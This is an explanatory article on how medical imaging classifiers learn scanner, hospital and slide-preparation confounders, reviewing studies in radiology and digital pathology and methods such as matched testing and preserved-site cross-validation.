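# Scanner and hospital confounders in medical imaging models: detection, removal and control

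## What is a confounder in medical imaging, and why does a classifier learn it?

A confounder in medical imaging is a factor, such as the scanner or the hospital, that affects how an image looks and is statistically linked to the diagnosis in a given dataset, but is not part of the disease. Models that read X-rays and MRI scans in radiology, or scanned tissue slides in digital pathology, can learn to use such a factor to predict the diagnosis. If most of the cancer images in a dataset come from one machine, a model can score well by recognising the machine, but it will then fail at a hospital where sick and healthy patients share equipment.

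### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier takes an image and outputs a probability for each possible label. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses a common arrangement in which an encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called the representation or embedding, and a small classification head turns that list into a prediction.

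To train the network, developers show it images with known diagnoses and compute a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is almost zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody tells the network what a tumour looks like, so it can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss.

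Many groups now start from a foundation model instead of training an encoder from scratch. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) defines a foundation model as one pretrained on data broad enough to support reuse across many tasks. Groups then fit a new head to the model or adjust its weights further. The new head learns from labelled images in the same way, so it can also learn confounders.

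Developers normally split their labelled images into a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to monitor progress, and a test set that stays untouched until the end (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020, *Causality matters in medical imaging*). All three usually come from the same pool, so a quirk of the pool turns up in the test set too.

Classifiers are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC. It equals the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the model ranks healthy cases above diseased ones more often than the reverse. This is rare in ordinary testing but common when a confounder's correlation with the disease is reversed in the test data. AUROC measures only the ranking, so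 it doesn't distinguish a ranking based on the scanner from one based on the lesion.

### What the equipment leaves in the image

An image is an imperfect measurement of the body, and every step in making it leaves something behind.

| Source of the trace | What it changes |
|---|---|
| X-ray detector | Sharpness, pixel size, texture of the noise |
| MRI field strength (1.5 or 3 tesla) | Contrast between tissues, ratio of signal to noise |
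| Radiation dose | Graininess in X-rays, streaks in CT |
| Reconstruction and vendor software | Smoothness, edge enhancement, brightness range |
| Text markers and tags | Letters or symbols in a corner, in a house style |
| Tissue stain | Hue and depth of colour on a slide |
| Tissue thickness | Darkness, overlap of cells |
| Slide scanner | Colour response, focus, file compression |

People can see some of these traces and miss others. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, imitated vendor denoising with a mild filter and low-dose imaging with added noise, both too faint to notice by eye, and neural networks exploited both. Among the shortcuts that other groups have documented, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the acquisition site of chest X-rays, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, and the ink that surgeons draw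 on skin. (A trace in the representation is a precondition for a shortcut and no proof that the model uses it, as *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) points out.)

In The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour slides and genetic data, the "tissue source site" is a code for the institution that supplied the tissue. It is often confused with the "tissue of origin", which is the usual term for the organ. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports separately how accurately models predict the organ, which requires learning biology, and the tissue source site, which only requires learning where the slide came from.

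### From a trace to a confounder

The trace a scanner leaves in an image does not by itself confound a model. If a model trains only on images from scanner A and a hospital then uses it with scanner B, its accuracy may well fall because the contrast and noise are unfamiliar. This is domain shift. Castro and colleagues call this form of it acquisition shift, meaning that the same anatomy now produces a different image. But the model cannot have used the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis, because the scanner never varied in training. The scanner is also no clue if the model trains on images from both machines and the proportion of sick patients is the same for each.

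The problem arises when the scanner and the diagnosis are correlated in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it connects the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and says a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that correlation. A dataset can therefore be full of spurious correlations while a particular model trained on it takes no shortcut. The survey also rightly criticizes machine-learning papers for using "confounder" loosely to mean any shortcut feature, when in causal analysis it means a common cause of two things.

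The hospital is a common cause of the image and the disease. Castro and colleagues describe the components needed to show this in a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the hospital to the scanner and on to the image, because the hospital buys the machine and sets the protocol. Another runs from the hospital to the disease, because hospitals differ in specialism, referrals and local population, and so in the share of their patients who are ill. A last arrow runs from the disease to the image, because tumours show up on scans.

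The image and the disease are now connected in two ways. The disease changes the image directly, which is the connection a doctor wants the model to use. The image also depends on the scanner, which depends on the hospital, and the hospital is in turn linked to the disease. This second path creates a statistical association between the image and the disease, even though neither causes the other through it. Comparing patients within one hospital removes this association, at least if the hospital assigns its scanners without regard to illness.

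Their own example is prostate cancer. A research team collects scans on a 3-tesla machine, mostly from younger men, and wants to use the model in clinics that have 1.5-tesla machines and a different mix of ages. Image quality and patient population change together, and Castro and colleagues warn that a model may wrongly learn that image quality predicts the risk of cancer. (For that to happen the training data must contain images of both qualities. A model that has seen only 3-tesla scans faces plain domain shift.)

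Scanner type is a confounder when it stands in for something that also affects who is ill. For example, if a cancer centre owns scanner A and a general hospital owns scanner B, scanner type is linked to disease before researchers collect any data. The glossary in *From Signals to Causes* (2026) gives scanner type as its medical imaging example of a confounder, which is odd if taken literally, since the make of a scanner doesn't cause cancer.

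The way researchers pick their cases can create the same link. For example, both hospitals might see cancer equally often, but a team might take its cancer cases from one hospital's archive and its healthy controls from a screening programme at the other. Scanner and disease are then unrelated among all patients but strongly associated in the dataset, because inclusion depended on both. Statisticians call inclusion a collider here, meaning a common effect of the two variables, and they call the resulting distortion selection bias. Doctors may also send the patients they are most worried about to the better machine, so that suspicion of disease determines the scanner. In everyday use, medical imaging researchers call the scanner a confounder in all of these situations.

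Images and labels alone are not enough to distinguish these histories. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses paired clinical examples to show that different causal structures can produce identical data, so someone has to know how the data were collected. The distinction matters because a link created by case selection will vanish once the model is used on ordinary patients, while one created by referral patterns may persist for years in the same two hospitals, where using it may even make the model more accurate. To decide whether a model should use such information, Jones, Castro and colleagues imagine the setting in which it will work and ask whether the causal path would still exist there. Age passes this test for Alzheimer's disease, but a scanner rarely does if the model is meant for use at other hospitals.

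### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, 500 of them from diseased patients. Scanner A took 450 of the diseased images and 50 of the healthy ones, and scanner B took the rest. A rule could label images by scanner alone, calling every image from scanner A diseased and every image from scanner B healthy.

| Setting | A, diseased | A, healthy | B, diseased | B, healthy | Accuracy of the rule |
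|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| No link between scanner and disease | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Link reversed | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

The rule's AUROC falls in the same way, from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1. A test set from the same pool as the training data would also give about 90%, so the developers would have no reason to worry.

A real classifier will usually use some real signs of disease as well. Suppose it also detects a sign that is right 80% of the time on either scanner, and that it weighs the two clues perfectly. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds of disease by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). Scanner A multiplies the odds by 9, and scanner B divides them by 9. A patient who shows the sign on scanner A gets odds of 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. The same patient on scanner B gets odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and is labeled "healthy".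 In this example the sign changes the model's confidence but never the label, which always follows the scanner. Accuracy therefore still falls to 10% when the link between scanner and disease reverses, even though the model has learned a real sign of disease.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the probability of a diagnosis given an image as p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x), where y is the diagnosis, x the image and a the group the image belongs to (in their case a group of patients, here a scanner). If the scanner can be identified from the image, p(a | x) is close to 1 for one scanner, and the model can apply a separate rule to each scanner. If the image contains no information about the scanner, the model has to use one averaged rule for all. Jones and Glocker identified patient groups from images with AUROCs ranging from 0.64, for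 sex from photographs of the retina, to 0.99, for sex from chest X-rays.

Juodelyte and colleagues produced the extreme reversal in the table using real scans. They added an artefact to diseased images in the training data at rates from 0 to 100%, then tested on images in which only the healthy cases carried it. For lung masses on CT, with a small tag as the artefact, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for networks pretrained on everyday photographs and to 0.22 for those pretrained on medical images. In the chest X-ray experiments, the AUROC on an ordinary test set rose as the link between artefact and disease grew stronger, so the usual check made the flawed models look better. These results show how heavily a network can come to depend on such a cue. However, the artefacts were artificial and the training sets small (500 images for CT, 248 for lung masses on X-ray), and few hospitals will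 ever see a complete reversal.

Testing on data from elsewhere would expose many such models. Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them, about a quarter.

### Why training favours the easy cue

In the worked example, the scanner was the better cue, at 90% against 80%, so any good learning algorithm would have used it. But neural networks often rely on an easy cue even when a harder one predicts better.

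Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a cue in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*: how reliably it indicates the label (predictivity) and how easily a network can extract it (availability). They generated artificial data with two cues and varied both properties. When one cue was much more available, networks relied on it more than was statistically optimal, even where it was the less predictive of the two. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse. In a test on images where the colours of a circle and a square each served as a cue, a standard image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. This matters for scanners because noise texture, contrast and stain colour extend across the whole image, while an early tumour may occupy a tiny part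 of it.

The difficulty of the true signal matters just as much. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked two pictures, each of which perfectly indicated the label in training. The lower picture, a coat or a dress, was the intended signal, and the upper one was the spurious cue. When the cue was easy, a handwritten 0 or 1, the network reached 99.95% accuracy on ordinary validation images but only 50.75% when the researchers blanked out the top half, so it had learned almost nothing about the clothes. When the cue was hard, an aeroplane or a car, blanking it out only reduced accuracy from 99.12% to 98.95%. A spurious cue therefore does damage when it is easier for that network to learn than the real signal, and in medical imaging the diagnosis is often harder to learn than the confounder.

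More data may not stop a classifier from learning a confounder. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to write down a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors, which grows with the number of images. With few images, a crude rule gives the shorter total because the rule itself is short. With more images, a complex and accurate rule gives the shorter total because it saves more bits on corrections than it takes to write down.

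In the worked example, the scanner rule is right 90% of the time and leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label, while a good disease rule is right 95% of the time and leaves about 0.29. Over 1,000 images, the disease rule saves about 183 bits on the labels, so it gives a shorter total description only if the rule itself takes less than 183 extra bits to write down. That is very little for a description of what a tumour looks like. With 100,000 images, the saving grows to about 18,300 bits, which is enough to cover the disease rule's extra length.

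The scanner cue is still useful at that point. If the two cues err independently, adding the scanner to the disease rule saves about another 0.12 bits per label, however many images there are. Marty and colleagues predict that, with very large datasets, the learner ends up combining the real signal with whatever reveals the environment. They also describe an intermediate range of dataset sizes, with enough data to rule out the crude shortcut but too little to justify learning the environment's signature. Their experiments with coloured and watermarked digits followed the predicted sequence. But this intermediate range depends on the signature being hard to learn, as their watermarks were. If a network can easily detect the scanner's trace, there may be no such range, and a larger collection with the same link between scanner and disease would then only strengthen the evidence for both cues.

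## How do scanners and hospitals become clues to a diagnosis in radiology?

The best-known cases in radiology date from 2018 to 2020 and involved networks that were small by current standards. More tightly controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 have produced the same failure in newer networks.

### Pneumonia models trained on pooled hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals around Indiana University. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of that gap comes from labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels counted a case as positive even if the radiologist only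 raised the possibility of pneumonia. The team trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and used the Indiana images only for external testing.

| Training data | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

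On a test set that mixed NIH and Mount Sinai patients, the model trained on both reached an AUROC of 0.931, far above its score at either hospital alone. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a diseased patient above a healthy one. In nearly three-quarters of these pairs in the mixed test set, the diseased patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ignoring the images and ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital, which gave an AUROC of 0.861.

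The pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below its internal score of 0.931 but still the best of the three Indiana scores. Pooling made the internal score useless for predicting performance elsewhere, but it did not obviously make the model worse at finding pneumonia. The Indiana scores are rough because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the link between hospital and disease. The team drew training cohorts of 10,000 patients from each hospital, held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it was 0.849 internally and 0.683 in Indiana. The internal gain is strong evidence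 that the network used the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, but the external loss is less certain because the confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong cue was the laterality marker, a metal letter that technicians place in the corner of the field to show left or right. Its style differs between hospitals. Cropping out the marker would still have left plenty of other evidence of the image's origin. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Each region's score also draws on surrounding pixels, so the true spread may be somewhat narrower.

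### COVID-19 and the worst case

In 2020 many teams built COVID-19 detectors with positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. In the worked example above, this would mean scanner A took every diseased image and scanner B every healthy one. Joseph Janizek, who helped to audit such models, described this to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, as "worst-case confounding", in which a system can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the disease.

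DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical detector and trained it on two datasets. The first followed common practice, combining 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH with 408 positive images gathered from scientific publications and websites. The second was meant to be less confounded, with both positives and negatives from the Valencia region of Spain, although the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different years.

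Models trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on held-out images from the same dataset and poorly on the other one. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 and from 0.992 to 0.76, a loss of about half of the models' performance above the chance level of 0.5. Drawing both classes from one region did not solve the problem. The gap remained with simpler networks, and also when patients counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image. This makes it unlikely that the models were finding real but invisible disease.

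The team used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction, to see what the models relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also laterality markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges and corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The team then trained a generative adversarial network to redraw negative images so that they looked positive, and the reverse. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but it also changed the markers and the image borders. The detectors reliably assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class.

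Highlighted pixels are weak evidence on their own, so DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of health. For the negative image, the log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the odds by several hundred.

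The other half of the marker swap shows why removing one cue is not enough. When the positive image received the negative image's marker, its log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, a large drop on that scale, but its predicted probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%. The patient's position, the borders and the rest of the image still indicated the positive collection, and the lungs may have contributed too. The swap doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the remaining confidence, and it covers only one pair of images. Still, a developer who had blanked out the markers and looked only at the final labels would have seen no difference for this patient and might have concluded that the markers didn't matter.

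These models probably did little direct harm. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty systems for purposes that remain unclear.

### Triage within one hospital

Both of those cases involve data from several sources, but a model built and used in one hospital may also be unsafe. Zech and colleagues had already found evidence of this at Mount Sinai, where staff take many X-rays with portable machines because the patients are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A network correctly identified the department for all 5,805 portable test images from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department.

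The researchers found the reason only after looking through the images. The wards used machines made by Konica Minolta, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive also stored the Fujifilm images with distinctive text and inverted colours, so air appeared white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

This shows that the trace exists and correlates with disease, but not that it improved the pneumonia model's performance much. So few of the portable images came from the emergency department that ranking patients by department alone would give an AUROC of about 0.51. The shortcut would be much more useful with two departments that had a bigger difference in illness, such as intensive care and an outpatient clinic.

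In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) examined the same hospital system in more detail. They gathered 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of them with a fracture, along with records of the patient (such as age, sex and a recent fall) and of how the hospital handled the case (such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority). They tried to predict fracture and each of these variables from the image alone. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for a priority order and 0.78 for fracture. A model that used only the records of how the hospital handled the case predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, higher than the image model's 0.78.

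To test whether the image model was detecting fractures at all, the team kept the model fixed and changed the test set. They matched each image with a fracture to one without, from a patient who was as similar as possible on a chosen list of variables. A model that detects the break in the bone should score about as well as before, because the break still separates the two groups, while a model that infers the fracture from the matched variables should no longer score well.

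| How the team chose the healthy cases | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than chance. Matching on age and sex, which a careful team might try first, revealed almost none of the confounding. Differences between scanners may also explain part of the fall from 0.76 to 0.67. When Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on symptoms, the odds of fracture on the two busiest scanners also became equal, as one would expect if staff chose scanners according to patients' complaints.

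However, the design of this model made it unusually dependent on the scanner. Rather than retrain the whole network, the team took an encoder trained on everyday photographs, compressed its output to the ten directions along which the X-rays varied most, and fitted a simple classifier to those ten numbers. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A hairline break in an image shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels would probably be lost in that compression, so the result is better evidence of what dominates an X-ray's representation than of how a well-trained fracture detector would behave.

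When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on a hip-fracture model that William Gale and others had built in Adelaide, however, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Gale's group had about twice as many training images, four times the fracture rate and partly hand-checked labels. They also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Fewer variables were available for matching in Adelaide, so the test was easier to pass. Even so, a model can evidently learn the disease despite many potential shortcuts in a hospital's data, if the disease is visible enough in the training data.

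### Controlled tests

Observational cases like these don't show which trace of the scanner or hospital misled the model, because hospitals differ in many ways at once. Several later groups have therefore created the link between a trace and the diagnosis themselves.

Juodelyte and colleagues began by classifying the confounders that might be varied. Patient-level confounders are either demographic (age, sex) or anatomical. Environment-level confounders are either external, such as a tag or a hospital device in the picture, or part of the imaging itself, such as noise, motion blur and brightness. This classification helps developers look for causes. For example, ethnicity may merely stand in for skin colour in photographs of the skin, and a developer who knows this can deal with skin colour directly.

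The advantage of pretraining on medical images, already visible with the tag, was larger with faint vendor-style denoising. In CT, the AUROC on the reversed test fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for encoders pretrained on ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs, but only from 0.83 to 0.60 for those pretrained on RadImageNet, which contains CT, MRI and ultrasound images. On X-rays with added noise, the advantage disappeared and both kinds of encoder relied heavily on the noise. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that RadImageNet encoders had never learned to disregard this kind of noise because their pretraining data included no X-rays. Both kinds relied less on noise when every image had some and only the amount differed. Pretraining on medical images therefore seems to help mainly against traces that resemble variation in the pretraining data.

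In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) asked which recorded features make the strongest shortcuts in breast MRI. They trained networks to distinguish slices with tumour from slices without, using scans from a collection of more than 900 patients with invasive breast cancer at one university hospital. They screened over 100 features of the patient, the device and the protocol. For each usable feature, they built training and validation sets in which every tumour slice had one value and every tumour-free slice had another. For example, all tumour slices might come from 1.5-tesla scanners and all tumour-free slices from 3-tesla scanners. The test set came from randomly chosen patients and had no such link between the feature and tumour. The results for one standard network, ResNet-50, were as follows.

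| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (largest baseline) | 76% | 82% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |
| Menopausal status | 85% | 71% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% |

The link between feature and label was perfect in every row except the baseline, so the differences must come largely from how easily the network could read the feature. Hermann and colleagues called this availability, as distinct from predictivity, and the same distinction appears here in real scans. The networks kept using the tumour when the feature was ethnicity or menopausal status, which leave only indirect signs in a breast MRI, but almost entirely stopped using it when the feature was field strength, which changes the whole image. Won and colleagues could not distinguish the two kinds of scan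 by eye. A transformer, a more recent type of network, did hardly better, with 55% on the field-strength test. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same pattern.

SpurBreast does not show how often such links occur. In the original collection, each patient has slices with and without tumour, so field strength is not naturally connected to the label. The orientation cue is even more artificial because SpurBreast created it by flipping images, but it resembles what happens when a lab accidentally processes its positive and negative images with slightly different code.

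A developer would think to record field strength, but might well treat machines of the same model as identical. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the German Cancer Research Center, examined four photoacoustic imaging machines of the same model. These machines send laser pulses into the body and record the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light, which reveals blood and its oxygen content. The four machines differed in sensor noise, laser energy, the membrane over the probe, and electrical interference. Some sensors were broken, and others responded slightly too early.

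For the tests on people, the team used calf images taken on two of the machines, from 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. They first tried to clean the images in five steps, which included repairing the signals of faulty sensors, averaging out noise and aligning the depth of the skin. A measure of statistical dependence between the image data and the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189, where 0 means no dependence. The same measure for the disease was about 0.04 before and after cleaning, so the cleaned images still depended much more on the machine than on the disease. A network could still identify the machine with an AUROC of 1.0.

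Bender and colleagues then varied the link between machine and disease. They measured it with the phi coefficient:

φ = (N₁d N₂h − N₂d N₁h) / √(N₁ N₂ Nd Nh)

Here N₁d is the number of diseased people imaged on machine 1, N₂h is the number of healthy people imaged on machine 2, and so on. N₁, N₂, Nd and Nh are the totals. A value of 0 means no link between machine and diagnosis, and 1 or −1 means that all the diseased people were imaged on one machine and all the healthy people on the other. (The training data in the earlier worked example have a φ of 0.8.) Every training set had 96 people, half of them diseased and half imaged on each machine, so that only the pairing of machine and diagnosis changed.

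Models trained at φ = 0, with no link between machine and diagnosis, performed about equally on both machines and stayed accurate whatever the link in the test data. Models trained at a φ of −0.5 maintained their AUROC only when the test data had a link at least as strong in the same direction. Bias was visible even at a strength of 0.25, with 30 of the 48 patients on one machine and 18 on the other. A small study could easily reach that imbalance by chance. At full strength, the models classified everyone on one machine as ill and everyone on the other as healthy.

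The disease was hard to detect in these images, with an AUROC of about 0.77 at best, while the machine was very easy to identify. Murali and colleagues found this combination the most dangerous. An easier diagnosis might tolerate a stronger link between machine and disease. The two machines were also different versions of the same model, one certified for the European market and one not, so the study can't show how easily two identical machines could be told apart.

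### Pooling, triage and marks

Equipment became linked to diagnosis in different ways in these cases, which affects whether testing the model at another hospital will expose the link.

When pooling data creates a link between a scanner or hospital and a diagnosis, the link exists only in the dataset, so external testing is good at revealing it. This kind of link is also the easiest to prevent. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. Bender and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the problem, in which a team scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later on the same machine. Ageing sensors or a software update can then make the two groups' scans differ, just as a second machine would.

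Triage creates a real link between portable X-rays and severe illness, and hospitals often share it because unstable patients get portable X-rays nearly everywhere. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that uses a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia may therefore pass an external test and still be of little use to a doctor, who already knows that the patient was too ill to move. In support of this concern, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex in images from unfamiliar hospitals, with AUROCs of at least 0.949. If either correlates with disease in both the training and external hospitals, a model that uses it as a shortcut will also score higher on the external test.

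Marks burned into the image, such as letters, arrows and inverted colours, usually just make a link created by pooling or triage easier to detect. They are the only traces people can see, so they are the natural ones to remove. Cropping to the organ of interest, as Gale's group did, removes most of them but leaves the noise, contrast and sensor faults in the tissue itself. Bender and colleagues could identify the machine with an AUROC of 0.98 from a patch of calf three millimetres across.

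## How strongly do pathology models encode where a slide was made?

Making a pathology image takes more manual steps than making an X-ray, so differences in hospital practice have more chances to affect the image.

### How a laboratory leaves its mark

After a biopsy or an operation, the laboratory either freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin wax. A technician cuts a very thin section, lays it on glass and stains it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification. The resulting whole-slide image is too large for most networks to process at once, so developers cut it into small squares called patches or tiles.

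In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trace a hospital's signature to every stage of preparing and scanning a slide. Freezing tissue and fixing it in formalin produce different artefacts. Colour depends on the stain's recipe and how long the tissue sits in it, and scanners differ in calibration, resolution and file compression. Hospitals also treat different patients, so part of the signature reflects real biological differences.

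Howard's team measured the signature by training networks to identify the institution that had supplied the tissue. They used data from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and trained a separate network for each of six cancer types. The average AUROC for telling one institution from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical details, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between the patients explain little of the signature.

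Colour differences are an obvious way for a model to identify the institution, and the usual remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours every image to match a reference. With every method Howard and colleagues tried, models could still identify the institution, with an average AUROC above 0.85 in all six cancers. Normalisation made some colour statistics more similar across institutions but had little effect on texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies together. Removing texture would also remove information about the tumour.

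They also ran a simulation on slides from one institution, the University of Pittsburgh. They raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 slides by no more than 5%, and a network could then distinguish these from 46 unaltered slides with an AUROC of 1.00. Converting the slides to normalised greyscale only reduced the AUROC to 0.934.

### The trouble with TCGA's site codes

Each tissue source site code in TCGA identifies one institution and one cancer type, so an institution that sent both breast and colon tumours has two codes. The lookup table for the codes, which the software file *barcode tables* reads, has one column for the institution and another for the disease.

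Each code therefore covers only one cancer type. A network that predicts the code across the whole atlas can narrow down the answer by recognising the organ, which makes it seem better at recognising laboratories than it is. Researchers also cannot test whether a model distinguishes two cancers within the same code.

Howard's team avoided this by working within one cancer type at a time, where each code identifies an institution. The other solution is to merge each institution's codes, as *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* did. Merging helps only where institutions supplied slides of several cancer types. Even among the five institutions that paper selected for their overlap in cancer types, only two supplied all five types under study.

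Confounding remains even within one cancer type. Among TCGA's breast cancer patients, ancestry, hormone receptor status, mutations in the gene TP53 and three-year survival without progression all varied significantly between institutions. Most patients got worse within three years at only two of the larger contributors, so a network could appear to predict a poor outcome by recognising slides from those two.

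### Keeping each site in one fold

Researchers who have only one dataset often use cross-validation. They divide the patients into equal groups called folds, train on all but one fold, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. An ordinary split puts patients from the same hospital in both the training and the test folds, so a model that has learned the hospital's signature can use it to score higher on the test.

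Howard's team proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold. The difficulty is that a random allocation of whole hospitals may leave one fold with most of the positive cases. To prevent this, they choose the allocation that minimises

Error = Σ_f Σ_c (Σ_s m_sc n_sf − Σ_s n_sf / k)²

Here m_sc is 1 if site s goes into fold c and 0 otherwise, n_sf is the number of patients from site s in category f (such as "mutation present"), and k is the number of folds. The bracket contains the number of category f patients in fold c minus the number an even split would give.

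Suppose four hospitals have 30, 10, 25 and 15 positive patients, and 10, 30, 15 and 25 negative ones. With two folds, the ideal is 40 positive and 40 negative patients in each. Pairing the first hospital with the second, and the third with the fourth, achieves this, for an error of 0. Pairing the first with the third puts 55 positive and 25 negative patients in one fold, and 25 positive and 55 negative in the other, for an error of 900.

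The team compared the two kinds of cross-validation on 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features. Switching from ordinary cross-validation to the other kind lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 were predicted less accurately after the switch and 20 could no longer be predicted.

| Feature | Cancer | AUROC, ordinary folds | AUROC, preserved sites |
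|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| Three-year progression-free survival | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |

Domain shift, here from unfamiliar staining, can also lower a model's accuracy at a new hospital. It can't be the main explanation for these losses, because accuracy barely fell for features that pathologists can see under the microscope, such as tumour grade, oestrogen receptor status and the difference between lobular and ductal breast cancer. The losses were largest for features with no obvious visual basis. Some of the mutations are rare, though, so chance may account for part of the change in their scores.

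The ancestry predictions also support the shortcut explanation. The University of Chicago was the only site contributing breast tumours where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides misclassified Chicago patients of European ancestry as African more often than networks trained without any Chicago slides. The comparison included only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry.

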